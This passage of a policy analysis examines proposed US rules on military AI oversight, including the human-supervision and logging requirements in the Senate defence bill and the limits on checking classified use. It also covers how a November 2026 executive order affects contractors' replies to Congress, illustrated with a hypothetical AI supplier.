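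The Senate Armed Services Committee included a narrower set of rules in its defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's text would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons and military AI, and that these systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but unlike a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it covers that red line of Anthropic's in much less detail than the company's other one, autonomous weapons.

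A requirement for human judgment can also become a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that an operator has at least some time to think before approving a strike. Inspectors could easily check compliance in the logs. But an operator who can catch an obvious mistake in five seconds would hardly have time to question why the system chose the target.

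The committee's rules may not become law this year. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate has not taken up its version since a procedural vote failed that month. Both bills expire if Congress does not agree on a final version by January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the committee, so he could reintroduce his rules.

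### Who can check a classified network

Any limit on use, in a contract or a statute, depends on someone being able to see how the agency uses the model. The supplier usually cannot see this on a classified network. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, which bars the supplier's staff from reading government data except where necessary. This protects the agency's secrets and the privacy of anyone in its files, but it leaves the supplier unable to tell whether officials are keeping to the limits they agreed to.

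Ledgate's cleared engineers might notice signs of surveillance abuse while fixing a fault. Two federal statutes protect contractors' employees who tell members of Congress about lawbreaking or serious danger, but, as National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out, they do not apply to the intelligence agencies. An engineer who reported abuse at one of those agencies, where it may be hardest to detect, would therefore have to rely on other law for protection.

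An inspector general can see classified systems and is probably best placed to do routine checks. But inspectors general belong to the executive branch, and the President can remove them. Congressional committees are more independent, but few have staff who could interpret a model's logs. Technical reviewers with security clearances could provide that expertise to both inspectors general and committees. They would need automatic access to the records, because if they had to ask the agency for each file, they would see only what it chose to provide.

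### The November order on replies to Congress

When the Pentagon resists a congressional inquiry, investigators often turn to its contractors for the same information. Crowell & Moring expected Smith to do this if he became chair. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies, surveillance and government technology among the subjects incoming committee chairs have promised to examine.

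On November 20, less than three weeks after the elections, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438. The order requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately notify the White House and their agency of any congressional request about their communications or work with the executive branch, including requests already received. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the President's power to keep some deliberations confidential. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that agencies must consider penalties for violations, including termination and debarment.

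If a Senate committee asks Ledgate whether the military command has used its model on Americans, Ledgate has to tell the command about the request, and the command can then help decide what the committee sees. The duty to withhold covers only "communications", so Ledgate could argue that usage logs fall outside it. But the order doesn't define its terms or set a time limit for the privilege review. It also has no detailed procedure for resolving disagreements, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* (2026).

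The White House argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they cannot rely on confidentiality. This concern has some merit because the government cannot claim privilege over a document if it does not know that Congress has asked for it. Requiring contractors to notify the government of such requests would solve that problem. The threat to a company's contracts goes much further, since Ledgate must choose between a possible contempt finding from Congress and the loss of its federal business.

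Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She warns that whistleblower law would not protect a company from termination or debarment for complying with a congressional request. A debarred company could argue that agencies may not use debarment as punishment, but it might lose months of business before a court agreed.

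The order will probably reach contractors through new contract clauses, which agencies would also use to require audits and incident reports. Congress could respond with a statute requiring AI contractors to send incident reports and usage records directly to named committees. The administration could still claim privilege over particular documents, but it could not cancel the duty by executive order. The President might veto a separate bill, so Congress would have a better chance of enacting the requirement if it attached it to defence spending that he wants.
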